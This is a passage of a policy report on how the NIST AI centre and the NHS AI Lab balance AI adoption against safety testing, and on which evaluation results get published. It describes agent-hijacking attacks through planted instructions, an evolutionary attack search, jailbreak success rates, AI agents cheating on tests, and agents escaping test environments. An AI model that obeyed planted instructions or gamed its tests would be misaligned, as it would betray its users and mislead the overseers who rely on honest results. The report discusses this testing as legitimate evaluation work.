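The AEC's handling of bad results carries over more easily to AI programmes, since an agency needs no licensing power to keep a report in draft. The practice may matter even more at a funder. Brookhaven's drafts contained little that was new to engineers, and the Idaho cooling tests reached the press within months because critics and members of Congress were already watching the AEC. But a programme that pays for the only trial of an AI tool in a working hospital may hold the only evidence, and few people outside the hospital may know the trial took place.

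## The AI centre at NIST: its mandate and its choice of work

The AI centre at NIST has none of the powers that the nuclear, aviation and drilling agencies had. Its influence comes from deciding which questions about AI the US government tests carefully. Since 2025 the centre has increasingly described its purpose as adoption, although its written mission and most of its work have changed less than its presentations.

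### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department set up the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2024, its mission was to advance the science and adoption of AI safety. The institute expected changes after President Trump took office in January 2025. That May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that, according to an early draft of the press release, the renamed institute would keep largely the same responsibilities.

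In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. In a slide, NIST (2025) described the center as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and joint research on "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems".

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and "SI" in its newer documents means AI. Its opening statement of purpose is the one from June 2025 with "SI" in place of "AI".

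### The mission, duty by duty

Below that opening statement, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six duties, which the table compares with the 2024 mission. That mission was a single sentence, so a duty missing from it was not necessarily new.

| Current duty | Compared with the 2024 mission |
|---|---|
| Write guidelines for measuring and improving security, and help industry develop voluntary standards | Reworded: "security" replaces "safety" |
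| Make voluntary agreements with developers and test for risks to national security | Narrowed to national security |
| Assess American and rival systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition | Added |
| Look for security holes, backdoors and foreign influence in rivals' systems | Added |
| Develop and run tests with other agencies, including defence and intelligence | Added |
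| Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and secure US dominance of international standards | Added |

None of the six contains the word "safety". Security is a narrower idea that concerns people who attack an AI system or use it as a weapon. Safety also covers harm from a system used as intended, such as a hospital tool that misses tumours.

Under its second duty, the centre must focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Such as" leaves the list open, but "demonstrable" could exclude many risks, because often nobody can demonstrate a risk until someone has built a test for it. Building tests is a large part of the centre's job, and if it waited for proof before working on a danger, it would study only dangers that others had already found. Still, measurable harms are a sensible starting point for a small team. The centre has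 not interpreted "demonstrable" very strictly so far. It has published research on AI agents that cheat on tests to get higher scores, which involves neither a cyberattack nor a weapon.

None of the centre's duties is to spread AI through the American economy. The word "adoption" appears only once, in the duty to assess the adoption of foreign systems.

### What NIST told its advisers

In March 2026 NIST briefed its outside advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. The slides (NIST, 2026) list five focus areas for the centre. The first is to support the "diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the U.S. economy", the second is to shape conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI, and the third is to track competition with China. The fourth is secure deployment, and the fifth is to protect American AI from adversaries.

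The first item is not among the centre's official duties. That is better evidence of priorities than the order of the bullet points, which shows little. NIST ended the briefing by asking the committee how to engage outsiders on "AI development and adoption", which areas of AI interested members but were not highlighted in the slides, and how to speed up partnerships and recruitment. NIST did not ask about harms, though a member worried about them could have raised them in answer to the second question.

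A later slide on the centre's testing gives a different impression, because a body with "safety" in its name could run most of the same tests. The centre tests models for general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, and for dangerous abilities in cyberattack, chemistry and biology. It also tests Chinese models and checks how well AI agents resist attack.

### Barriers that buyers can see

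The goal of promoting adoption has more influence on the centre's plans for health care, financial services and education. NIST and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy arranged online roundtables for spring 2026 on "barriers to adoption" in these sectors. They wanted examples of successful and unsuccessful adoption. The roundtables were meant to produce a "roadmap of CAISI AI evaluation projects to lower barriers" and a published list of barriers for other agencies to address.

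A barrier is anything that keeps a hospital, bank or school from using AI, and often it will be a real doubt about safety. Suppose a bank refuses to buy an AI system for judging loan applications because it fears the system will leak customers' records. A test for leaks would belong on the roadmap. It would be a proper safety test even though its purpose was to increase sales, and it might show that the bank's fear was justified.

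But suppose the system also turns down creditworthy people from certain neighbourhoods, and the bank neither notices nor loses much money. That fault doesn't stop anyone from buying the system, so it has no obvious place in a roadmap for lowering barriers to adoption. A programme that starts from barriers will find the risks that worry buyers but tend to miss risks to other people. The examples of unsuccessful adoption could reveal some of these, but only if someone at the roundtable knows about people such as the rejected applicants.

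This framing came partly from the White House. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to bring together people in sectors such as health care, energy and agriculture to speed up the "development and adoption of national standards for AI systems" and measure how much AI raises productivity. The instruction did not include measuring harm. But adopting a standard is different from adopting a product, and a strict standard could slow sales. At the roundtables, the emphasis shifted from adopting standards to adopting AI itself.

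This is a real change from the plan's wording, but it hardly defies the White House, since a White House office helped to run the roundtables. The White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* also credits the administration with "accelerating responsible AI adoption across government and industry". The centre's political superiors evidently want adoption, whether or not the centre's listed duties include promoting it.

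NIST's AI consortium, through which more than 290 organisations work with the centre, has changed in a similar way. In May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety" from the name "AI Safety Consortium" and wrote in its summary of the change that the group "will focus on AI innovation and adoption". NIST linked the change to "newly expanded goals" and the Action Plan, according to The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper. Yet all six of the consortium's task groups work on measuring and evaluating AI.

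### Standards and tests for AI agents

The centre launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. AI agents carry out tasks over many steps, such as managing email, writing code or shopping. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* presents weak confidence in agents mainly as a commercial problem that could lead to "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption". The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work with other systems, and research on agents' security and identity. Even the security research is meant to "enable new use cases" and promote "trusted adoption".

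The centre's work is more useful for safety than this language suggests. It asked the public how to make AI agents secure and received about 400 responses. Its questions covered how to measure security, and how to limit and monitor what an agent can access once it is in use.

The centre also tests for agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email. Its staff built a copy of an office software suite and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They later built a system that searches for attacks by an evolutionary method, trying many variations and developing the ones that work best. The system measures how much searching it takes to break each model. NIST says it chose this approach because ordinary security benchmarks often make models look more robust than they are against an attacker who adapts.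 Companies choosing an agent and people trying to prevent harm would both want to know how well a model resists such an attacker.

An agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government, links the centre's tests more closely to purchasing decisions. NIST describes the agreement as support for AI evaluation during procurement for USAi, the GSA's AI platform for federal agencies. The centre has no power to ban products, but a bad result could lead a buyer to reject one. A good result could speed up a purchase, particularly if each agency no longer has to run its own checks.

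### Drones, power grids and guidance documents

NIST does some of its most openly promotional work outside the centre. In December 2025 it announced $20 million for two new centres, one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattack, in partnership with the non-profit MITRE Corporation. NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, said the goal was "to remove barriers to American AI innovation" and speed up the use of American AI around the world.

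By August 2026, according to NIST, the manufacturing centre had started a project that aims to use AI to increase production capacity for civilian and military drones tenfold in two years. The infrastructure centre is to speed the development of agents that very quickly detect cyberattacks on systems such as power grids, water plants and hospitals, and repair the damage. These agents could prevent serious harm, but they could also cause it, for example by quickly making harmful changes to a water plant's computers.

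NIST expects the two centres to produce technology evaluations and to reduce "risks from reliance on insecure AI". But it describes both projects as two-year sprints towards commercial and industrial deployment. In its announcements, NIST gives a production target for the drones but does not specify any test result that would halt either project.

The AI centre's guidance documents devote more space to safety. Its draft advice on automated evaluations explains how to make test results valid, transparent and reproducible, and a companion document argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their analysis. Another document draws on workshops and a literature review to describe how organisations monitor AI after deployment and where they struggle. In autumn 2026 the centre published practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test AI. It also asked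 for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using AI. In principle, the same methods could measure how much AI helps someone make a weapon or do office work.

NIST is also planning security standards for AI data centres. It has been unusually frank about intending to balance security against construction delays, "operational friction" and other factors.

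The table sorts the main projects by what would count as success. A project serves uptake if success means more use of AI, and safety if its results would be just as valuable with no new users. Some projects serve both.

| Work | Who leads it | Mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Roundtables on barriers to adoption | NIST and the White House | Uptake |
| Manufacturing centre | NIST and MITRE | Uptake |
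| Infrastructure centre | NIST and MITRE | Both |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | AI centre | Both |
| Testing for federal procurement | AI centre and GSA | Both |
| Guidance on automated evaluations | AI centre | Both |
| Guidance on post-deployment monitoring | AI centre | Safety |
| Guidance on incident readiness | AI centre | Safety |
| Tests for cyber, chemical and biological dangers | AI centre | Safety |

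Funding is less evenly split between adoption and testing than the list of work is. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the AI centre for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The MITRE award would also come to $10 million a year if NIST spends it evenly over the two-year sprints. NIST also planned to put up to $70 million over five years, or up to $14 million a year, into an institute for AI in manufacturing. On these figures, NIST would spend up to $24 million a year on bringing AI into factories and infrastructure, and at most $10 million on the centre that tests models.

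The comparison is rough because the infrastructure money pays for cyberdefence and some of the centre's budget goes to promoting adoption. But a centre with $10 million cannot test everything, so a roundtable that decides which evaluations come next also affects what stays untested.

### What the centre gains from its friends in industry

Developers do not have to show the centre anything, but its defenders can fairly point out that they show it a lot. Its agreements with developers let it examine models before and after release and share the results with them confidentially so that they can improve their safeguards. The agreements also waive terms of service, so the centre's staff can try to break a model's protections in ways that might put an outside researcher in breach of contract.

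Yet the centre made its first access agreements when it was still the Safety Institute, so it evidently did not need a promotional role to get access then. Such a role may have become more useful under an administration that objects to "overly burdensome regulation", but nobody can observe what access a centre devoted only to safety would have had after 2025.

Continuity is a better argument. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, described the 2025 change as the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", in a statement MacKenzie published in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The hijacking work supports this reading, since staff published their first experiments in January 2025, before the renaming, and the centre was still building on them in March 2026. The centre also chairs a task force that includes the National Security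 Agency and the National Institutes of Health, so its testers can draw on expertise that a new body would take time to assemble. Dropping the word "safety" was a small concession if it kept that team together.

The trust argument is most convincing for agents. If an email can hijack a company's agent, the company could lose money or data, so it has a reason to want someone to find the fault before it buys the agent. Safety testing and adoption probably help each other here, as in the favourable case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

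### Harms that are nobody's barrier

The same reasoning works badly when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer. None of the centre's four kinds of test is designed to show whether a loan system discriminates or a medical tool misses tumours. The Action Plan also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

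NIST still does some work on wider harms through its Information Technology Laboratory, whose Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI programme helps organisations judge the good and bad effects of deployment. But the centre has the agreements that give access to unreleased models, so leaving these harms to another laboratory may mean that nobody in government looks for them before release.

The duty to resist foreign regulation creates a sharper conflict than anything in the slides about adoption. Suppose the centre finds that an American model gives dangerous help with chemical weapons while a foreign government is considering a rule to require stronger safeguards. Publishing the finding would strengthen the case for the rule, but the centre would also have to represent US interests abroad and decide whether the rule was "burdensome and unnecessary". A defender can reply that a rule against a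 proven danger would not count as unnecessary. Even so, foreign officials would have good reason to discount any reassurance from a tester with this duty, which makes even the centre's honest findings less useful.

Other critics are more concerned about the centre's lack of power than its loyalties. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework in October 2026 under which NIST would set standards for the most advanced models. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the standards would cover loss of control and agents that escape secure test environments. Government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. The framework has no legislative text yet, and its penalties are undecided. Cantwell would give NIST a larger safety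 role instead of moving the work to a separate agency.

### Senate bill S.3952

The centre has no statute of its own, so the commerce secretary could remake it in 2025 without Congress. S.3952, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would make it harder to do so again. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the bill in February 2026 with Cantwell and two other senators. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI supported it in a statement from Senator Young's office (2026), arguing that American leadership "means nothing if the models we develop can't be trusted".

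The bill is still in committee. The bill-tracking site Modern Action lists its latest action as a star print, a corrected reprint. But in June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a House bill for the same centre under another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Roll Call reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

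S.3952 would give the centre a plainer mission than it has now. The centre would help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for the "robust assessment of artificial intelligence systems". Its 17 functions would include assessing reliability and accuracy and detecting AI-generated images, audio and text, so its work would cover some harms outside national security. It would also have to speed up the adoption of national AI standards and identify ways to promote AI development. The functions do not include spreading AI through the economy or resisting foreign regulation. A separate part of the bill assigns work on regulatory barriers to innovation to the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office.

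In these respects the bill would put into law a milder dual mandate than the centre has acquired in practice. But the bill lists what the functions "include", so a later commerce secretary could probably add to them.

The bill would give NIST no new enforcement powers, and it would let companies decide which of the material they supply is confidential. Only the company and the centre could see that material, although NIST's director could release combined data without identifying details. These confidentiality rules should encourage companies to cooperate, but they could also make it hard for the centre to warn another agency about a particular product if the evidence came from confidential files.

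The bill's weakest provision concerns a separate seven-year testing programme that NIST and the Energy Department would run. The programme would have to prioritise finding security weaknesses in AI systems. But the bill requires only two measures of its success: how well it encourages partnerships, and its effect on the "integration and use of artificial intelligence systems" in the public and private sectors. Neither counts the weaknesses that testers find or developers fix.

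This puts managers in much the same position as Holmstrom and Milgrom's schoolteacher. A manager who wants a good report to Congress after three years would do better to recruit partners and users than to spend months on one difficult test. Congress could add a third measure, such as the number of serious faults that developers repair after a test, but managers would then have a reason to classify minor faults as serious.

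## The AI centre at NIST: which test results are published

NIST's website has eight evaluations by the centre of particular AI models, four of them done with foreign partners. The first three covered American models and the next five Chinese ones. In the table, a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse, and an open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run.

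| Published | Model | Developer | What the centre reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 Nov 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic (US) | With the UK institute: known jailbreaks beat its safeguards in most cases |
| Nov 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | With the UK and Singapore institutes: small changes in method moved the scores |
| Dec 2024 | o1 | OpenAI (US) | With the UK institute: tests of biology, cyber and software skills, but not of safeguards |
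| 30 Sept 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek (China) | Behind US models in performance, cost and security |
| 12 Dec 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI (China) | Most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind leading US models |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | About eight months behind the US frontier, but cheap to run |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release; mixed results on safeguards |
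| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | With the UK institute: well below the best US models at cyberattack |

NIST also lists an item about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August 2026. That item would be the ninth. The table leaves out the centre's research on agent hijacking and on cheating in tests, which examined those problems rather than one company's model.

The centre has published unfavourable results about an American product at least once. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the centre, then called US AISI, and its British counterpart both got past the model's safeguards, the British "routinely". They gave Anthropic the findings before the model's release and published them four weeks after it. The British institute held back its biology results, which shows that the two bodies could withhold a sensitive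 part of an evaluation and still publish the rest. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 the next month, they did not cover safeguards.

### More than 40 evaluations

By 5 May 2026 the centre had completed "more than 40" evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The trade outlet MeriTalk also reported the figure. The Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the testing agreements that month without explanation, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a commentary from the AI news site Transformer.

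The share of the 40 evaluations that had been published depends on what NIST meant by "such evaluations", a phrase it used just after describing tests under agreements with developers. Read literally, the phrase excludes tests of the Chinese models and Llama, which the centre could test without an agreement. Only the reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 would then count as published, which is less than 5 per cent. If NIST meant every evaluation, six reports had appeared by that date, or less than 15 per cent.

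Readers know that dozens of results exist but not which models they concern, so they can't mark down a particular seller for its silence, as buyers do in Milgrom's model.

### Confidential results and downloadable models

The centre's agreements with American developers account for much of the gap, because they provide for "confidential sharing of evaluation results", in the words of NIST's March 2026 briefing. Developers often hand over models with some or all of the safeguards removed, and a company might stop providing such models if it expected the results to become public. The centre also cannot easily publish a report on a model whose existence is still a trade secret.

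Confidentiality does not rule out publication. The centre published reports on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2024, after both companies had signed agreements with it. It has since renegotiated those agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan. The terms may therefore be tighter now, though the briefing mentions no ban on publishing.

Since then the companies have done some of the reporting themselves. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) announced that the centre had found security issues in both companies' systems. For details it referred readers to the companies' own blog posts, which described the improvements they had made as a result. Users benefit if the companies fixed everything, but readers of the posts cannot check this because each company decided what to disclose about its own faults.

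The centre can publish test results on Chinese models without asking anyone because their weights are open. For its GLM-5.2 tests, it downloaded the model from a public website and ran it on its own servers. But open weights can't fully explain which models get their own reports. Some American models have open weights too, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, which the centre has tested at length but only as a comparison in its reports on DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking.

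Limited staff time may also explain why some results are not published, since the centre is small and a careful report takes work. But it finished a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2 only 22 days after the model came out, so it can write quickly when it has a reason to.

### An instruction to publish on China

In the 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the centre to study Chinese frontier models and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of the models' censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. In a matching item on national security, it told the centre to build and maintain evaluations but did not mention publishing them. Since the plan came out, every model evaluation in the table has been of a Chinese developer's model.

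However, the centre has not followed the instruction closely. It tested censorship in its first two reports on Chinese models. In the second, it found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. The three reports from May to July 2026 have no censorship results and cover ability, cost, security and safeguards instead. The plan's sentence on publishing does not mention these subjects, but the centre has a separate duty to assess rivals' systems.

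Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained about this in a letter to the commerce secretary and asked whether the centre would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda (Khanna, 2026). So the plan helps explain the choice of country but not the choice of subject.

Political preference is easiest to see in how officials presented the first report. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Whatever his motives, the test results would matter to a buyer. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as the American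 models to obey an attacker's planted instructions.

Later reports are harder to use as advertising for American models. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 about as capable as a leading American model from six months earlier, and probably the best model that anyone could download. The centre also found it more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models, a result that a body publishing only what helped American sales would have left out.

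The documents best support two explanations: confidential agreements keep most American results private, and the White House asked for publication on Chinese models. That request is a political preference, but the White House stated it openly. Judged against the centre's instructions, the choice of country does not reflect bias by its staff. None of these documents shows that anyone withheld an American result because it was bad, but an outsider can't rule that out without a list of the 40 evaluations.

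### Eight months behind

The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much a published finding can depend on the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The centre used item response theory, a method from school examinations, with models in place of pupils and tasks in place of exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)), so a model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The centre chose the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of passes and failures. It then converted ability to a points scale on which an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task.

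V4 Pro scored 800 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about three times in four and GPT-5.5 about 93 times in 100. These are the results behind the scores, as percentages:

| Benchmark | Subject | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 |
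| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench | Software | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46 | 63 | 79 |

On the first six benchmarks, V4 Pro averages 88 per cent and Opus 4.6 averages 87. Nearly all of the overall gap between them comes from the last three. The centre's weighting adds to the gap because it counts each of the five subjects equally. ARC-AGI-2 therefore counts for as much as the three mathematics tests combined, and so does the cyber benchmark, where the centre estimated V4 Pro's score from a subset of the tasks.

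The centre's estimate is probably fairer than DeepSeek's. The centre committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which ones to report. DeepSeek could fairly object that the centre built two of the three decisive benchmarks and that outsiders can't rerun PortBench, which is private. But keeping a test private prevents developers from training a model on its questions, deliberately or not. Nine benchmarks can't justify a figure that sounds as exact as "eight months".

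Test settings also affect scores. The centre acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, software and computing budgets. The earlier Llama exercise showed how large such effects can be. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the American, British and Singaporean teams, who wrote their prompts differently, scored one model at 82.7, 73.3 and 77.5 on the same reading test. A gap of two or three points between models therefore means little, but test settings are less likely to explain gaps of 14 to 17 points on three separate tests.

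The centre compared the cost of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model left after it excluded those that performed much worse or had much higher prices. This choice did not favour DeepSeek, but V4 Pro was still cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks. In the centre's report on older DeepSeek models seven months earlier, an American model had been 35 per cent cheaper on average.

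CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has a different weakness. It measured the American models' abilities with the companies' outer layer of safeguards switched off, and their safety with that layer on. Each choice makes sense alone, because the first measures the most a model can do and the second measures what the public can get from it. But together they show the American models at their most capable and their safest, a combination no ordinary customer can buy. The Chinese models ran on the centre's servers, without any extra filters that Z.ai or DeepSeek might apply on their own services. The centre warned that tests of those services could give different results.

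UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* supports at least one of the GLM-5.2 findings. Like the NIST centre, UK AISI found the model similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks. Opus 4.6 was four months old at the time, so the two bodies agree that the Chinese lag in this field was short.

### The red-teaming report that NIST did not release

NIST has also withheld work unrelated to China or secret models. In October 2024 it ran a red-teaming exercise with Humane Intelligence, an organisation that tests AI systems. About 40 researchers attacked AI systems to find their faults before someone hostile did. They found 139 ways to make the systems misbehave, but NIST never released the report on the exercise.

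WIRED revealed this in August 2025. Its sources said that NIST had held back several AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. One said that publishing had already become difficult under President Biden. If they are right, officials censored themselves before anyone ordered them to. But the sources are anonymous, and NIST has not publicly given a reason. Embarrassment is another possible motive, because participants in the exercise found some of the risk categories in NIST's own guidance too vague to use.

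The exercise was part of Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, not the AI centre. In November 2025, NIST published a report on ARIA's pilot, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). Five organisations submitted seven AI applications for three invented scenarios, called TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder. Testers examined the applications through model testing, red teaming and field testing with users. Reviewers then annotated the conversations, and the testers filled in questionnaires.

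The ARIA pilot was separate from the exercise covered by the missing report, although both involved red teaming. The pilot had its own scenarios, and its published summary, which mostly describes procedure, mentions neither Humane Intelligence nor the 139 faults. The summary's publication under the Trump administration is evidence against the idea that officials banned the release of everything from ARIA, but it does not include the 40 researchers' findings.

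The risk of helping attackers might justify cutting or delaying some of the 139 findings, but it would hardly justify withholding the criticisms of NIST's guidance, which other testers could have used to avoid the same problems.

### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, made secrecy a formal part of federal AI testing. Budd (2026), a Republican senator's letter to two White House officials, describes the order's main steps. The Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must build a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how good advanced models are at cyberattack and defence. The three officials also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director then decides when developers and researchers may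 see the assessments.

Companies take part voluntarily. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the order calls for a framework that lets companies give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

Neither NIST nor its parent department is among the three bodies in charge. The centre could still contribute through the taskforce it chairs, which includes the NSA and CISA and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. But Gizmodo, citing the *Wall Street Journal*'s unnamed sources, reports that some officials believe the order gives a new group work the centre was already doing. The new arrangement also relies on a weakened CISA. The Brennan Center, a law and policy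 institute, noted that the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

A week after the signing, the *Journal* reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. The officials worried that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre was expected to keep testing and share results within the government.

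There are good reasons for some of this. The NSA knows more about cyberattacks than NIST does, and a detailed account of what a model can break into could show criminals which model to use. Budd accepted the need to protect critical infrastructure but still asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", because published findings help other researchers and had alerted businesses to DeepSeek's security flaws.

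The NSA director's power over sharing deserves more attention than the pause. The centre's own agreements return results to the developer, but under the order even the developer may have to wait for the NSA's permission, which could delay fixes.

It is also unclear whether secret results have much influence inside the government. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the model concerned only days earlier, but its evaluations apparently had little effect on the decision. Fall resigned as director in July after three months. The White House had removed his predecessor, Collin Burns, after four days.

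After the pause began, the centre still published its GLM-5.2 report on 17 July and its Kimi K3 report six days later. Officials had either lifted the pause or never applied it to Chinese models. In August, Khanna was still asking the commerce secretary why the centre's reports had been blocked.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives detailed results from a simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers also disclosed that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

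Results for American models have also reached the public indirectly. The centre's GLM-5.2 report gives scores on two cyber benchmarks for Mythos Preview, an early version of the model that had worried officials. Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 21 per cent for GLM-5.2. The centre evidently considered those scores safe to publish for comparison, so the risk of misuse alone can't explain why it has published no separate report on an American model since 2024.

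## The NHS AI Lab: paying for AI products and for their evaluation

The NHS AI Lab, which ran from 2019 to 2024, paid companies to put AI into hospitals and paid researchers to find out how well that AI worked. This made it closer to the products it judged than NIST's AI centre is, because NIST's centre tests models that companies build with their own money. The government's National AI Strategy said the Lab's purpose was to "accelerate the safe adoption" of AI in health and care. The Lab began within NHSX, a digital unit with staff from the Department of Health and Social Care and from NHS England, which manages the health service.

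Published figures for the NHS AI Lab's budget differ widely. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, announced £250 million in August 2019. A spending review later cut this to £143.5 million, according to *Independently evaluating the impact of the NHS AI Lab* by Arden & GEM, the NHS support unit that did the economics for the Lab's official evaluation. The University of Edinburgh's *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab* puts the launch funding at £170 million without explaining the figure, which may be an intermediate budget. NHS England put the total at £139 million in Digital Health News' *DHSC slashes investment in NHS AI Lab by £111m* (2024). The Lab therefore probably had about £140 million to spend, a little over half of what Hancock had announced.

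### Who picked the products

Most of the money went to the AI in Health and Care Award, a competition for companies and research teams. The Award committed £113 million to 86 technologies, according to NHS England's *The Artificial Intelligence in Health and Care Award*, but a 2024 government contract puts the totals at £102 million invested and £123 million committed.

The Award had four phases. Phase 1 paid up to £150,000 to find out whether an idea was feasible. Phase 2 paid for prototypes and early data on safety and efficacy, and phase 3 for a first test in real health care. Phase 4 was for products that regulators already allowed on the market but that had "insufficient evidence to merit large-scale commissioning or deployment" (NHS England, *Artificial Intelligence in Health and Care Award 2020 Call for Applications*, 2020). Each phase 4 product would go into three to five hospitals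 or other care providers, and an outside team would study it there.

It makes sense to combine promoting AI with assessing it here, because a company with no NHS customers would struggle to arrange such a study alone. The Award also had to meet the accounting rules for research spending, which require a project's final outcome to be uncertain, so at least on paper, NHS England was paying to learn something new.

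But the Accelerated Access Collaborative, which ran the competition, had a remit to "remove barriers to uptake of innovations". Its staff screened the phase 4 applications, and outside assessors, including clinicians and AI experts, scored them. A panel made the decision after peer review and a shortlist from an advisory group. The Collaborative's chief executive and NHSX's head of digital health and AI jointly chaired the panel, and the chief executive of NHS England ratified the ranked list.

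The assessors judged phase 4 applications on five criteria: fit with NHS and government priorities, expected benefits to health and care, affordability, risk, and whether the project could be delivered and sustained. The expected benefits could include improvements in safety. The risk criterion covered "potential risks to project success", which included clinical risks alongside technical and commercial ones. A reviewer could have raised a danger to patients under this criterion, but its wording encouraged applicants to treat such a danger as a risk to the project. Products under a safety alert from the medicines and devices regulator were ineligible.

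This was consistent with the Lab's instructions to speed up adoption. But because the panel was looking for the most promising products, even a perfect set of evaluations would provide little evidence about the average AI product on sale to hospitals.

### Evidence for adoption

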